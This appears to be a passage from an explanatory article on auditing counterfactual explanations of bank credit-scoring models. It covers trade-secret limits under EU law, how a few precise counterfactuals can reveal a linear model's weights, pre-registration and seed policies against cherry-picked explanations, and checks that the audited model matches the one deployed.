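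Pooled explanations can still expose a false claim about the model. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear scorecard, a common choice in retail banking. It tells a woman that she would have got the loan with an income above 50,000 euros, and a man that he would have got it with 50,000 or less. A linear score gives income the same weight for everyone, so a higher income can't help one applicant and hurt the other. Either the model isn't linear or at least one of the explanations is false. If the bank had made no claim about its model, the two explanations would be consistent.

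### Trade secrets and copied models

Companies have reasons not to disclose everything an auditor wants to see. Dun & Bradstreet argued that it had no duty to tell the customer more, on grounds of trade secrecy. Austrian law supported such refusals by generally excluding access to personal data when that access would reveal a trade secret.

The Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't allow a general exclusion of this kind. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. The authority or court can then compare the explanation with the actual calculation, even if the applicant never sees the formula.

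But this process can be slow. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was inadequate, and the customer was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years later. An authority also needs enough technical expertise to check a complicated model it receives.

Counterfactual explanations seem to avoid the conflict, since Wachter and colleagues proposed them as a way to explain decisions without disclosing the algorithm. For a simple model, however, a few precise counterfactuals can disclose everything. Suppose the applicant with 40,000 euros and three missed payments receives two of them: an income 3 units higher, or two fewer missed payments. Each change closes the same gap in the score, so each feature's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the required change. The weights are therefore in the ratio

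1/3 : −1/2 = 2 : −3.

An income of 40,000 euros with one missed payment lies on the decision boundary, where 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 5. Anyone who knows that the model is linear can now reproduce every decision the bank makes.

If the model has 20 continuous features, all with nonzero weights, 20 such counterfactuals would be enough to copy it. The calculation requires exact crossing points, so rounded values would give only an approximate copy.

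More flexible models take more explanations to copy. Even imprecise explanations can help. Anchors, for example, more than halved the number of queries Yadav and colleagues needed to estimate a linear model's weights. A counterfactual close to the decision boundary can be even more informative, because it shows where the decision changes.

Applicants could test a bank's claim to use a linear model by pooling the counterfactual explanations in their letters, but a competitor could use the same letters to help copy the model. A company may therefore reasonably limit how many counterfactuals one user can request, or round the values it reports, though both measures make auditing harder. Giving an auditor confidential access reduces this conflict, because the auditor can examine the model without publishing the results of individual queries.

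### Safeguards before and after an explanation

Cherry-picking is hard to detect afterwards, so Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the company's choices in advance. The company would specify the model, search method, ranking criterion, permitted changes and all other settings. It should state computing limits as a number of steps, because a time limit can give different results on a faster computer. They also suggest that regulators agree on common standards for sectors such as banking, so that each company doesn't write its own rules.

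If the bank files this procedure with a regulator before it explains any decisions, it can't later choose whichever criterion makes its explanation look best. But the procedure can still be a bad one. Its explanations will never show that missed payments matter if only income is allowed to change, or that the model discriminates by sex if sex must stay fixed. Such restrictions may be sensible for advice but unsuitable for an audit, so a regulator might require a separate procedure for each. It would also have to approve new procedures when models change, or banks could explain new models with outdated settings.

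Published code and seeds let an auditor try to reproduce an explanation. If the auditor gets a different result from the same model, code and seed, either the explanation did not come from the declared procedure or the declaration was incomplete. An identical result shows that the procedure could have produced the explanation, but not that the company ran it only once or reported everything it found.

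For methods that depend on chance, Hinns and colleagues suggest choosing seeds by a fixed policy or combining results over several seeds. The auditor could instead draw the seeds at random after the bank has registered its code. The bank would then no longer choose the seed, but it would still choose the method and criterion. Publishing everything needed to reproduce an explanation also conflicts with secrecy, because it means publishing the model as well as the search program. A regulator could run the code confidentially, but applicants would then have to trust the regulator's check.

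Auditors can avoid selection by the company if they generate the counterfactuals themselves. They choose the cases, run several methods and see every result, including those that change sensitive features. The search methods still have limits, and even when auditors search honestly, they can miss a penalty like the one for group B in the earlier example. They should therefore also test matched pairs, and the number they need depends on how rare the effect is.

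All these tests work only if the audited model is the one that makes the real decisions. The Austrian customer's case shows why this needs checking, since the score she received appeared to contradict the decision against her. An auditor can submit a random sample of past applications to the model and compare its decisions with those in the letters applicants received. If 299 decisions all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of past decisions would differ. The sample has to come from complete records, and the bank must have kept the model version and threshold it used at the time.

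An audited model that matches the company's past decisions may still respond differently from the deployed model to altered applications. A company can also build a model that produces reassuring ICE curves or counterfactuals but treats real applicants differently than these suggest. Access to the deployed model's code and internals makes such behaviour easier to investigate, but a complex model may still be hard to understand, and the company can replace it after the audit.

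Regulators have some powers to obtain this access. The EU's amended AI Act lets the AI Office order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them and retain relevant data and documents. The office can also appoint independent auditors. These powers cover the systems the office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the general-purpose AI model they are built on and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities would normally supervise a bank's own credit model.

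Access to a model also doesn't provide the personal data needed to compare groups. The amendment helps by extending an existing permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The permission previously covered developers of high-risk systems, and now also covers companies that use those systems and developers and users of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary and meet strict safeguards.

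Auditors who doubt that a company's test system behaves like its public service can apply through the same channel as customers, as the mystery shoppers did for car insurance. This tests the service people actually use, including any rules applied after the model produces its score. It is slower than querying a model directly and usually reveals only the final offer or refusal, so auditors may be able to show that two otherwise identical applicants receive different decisions, but not whether the model or a later rule caused the difference.
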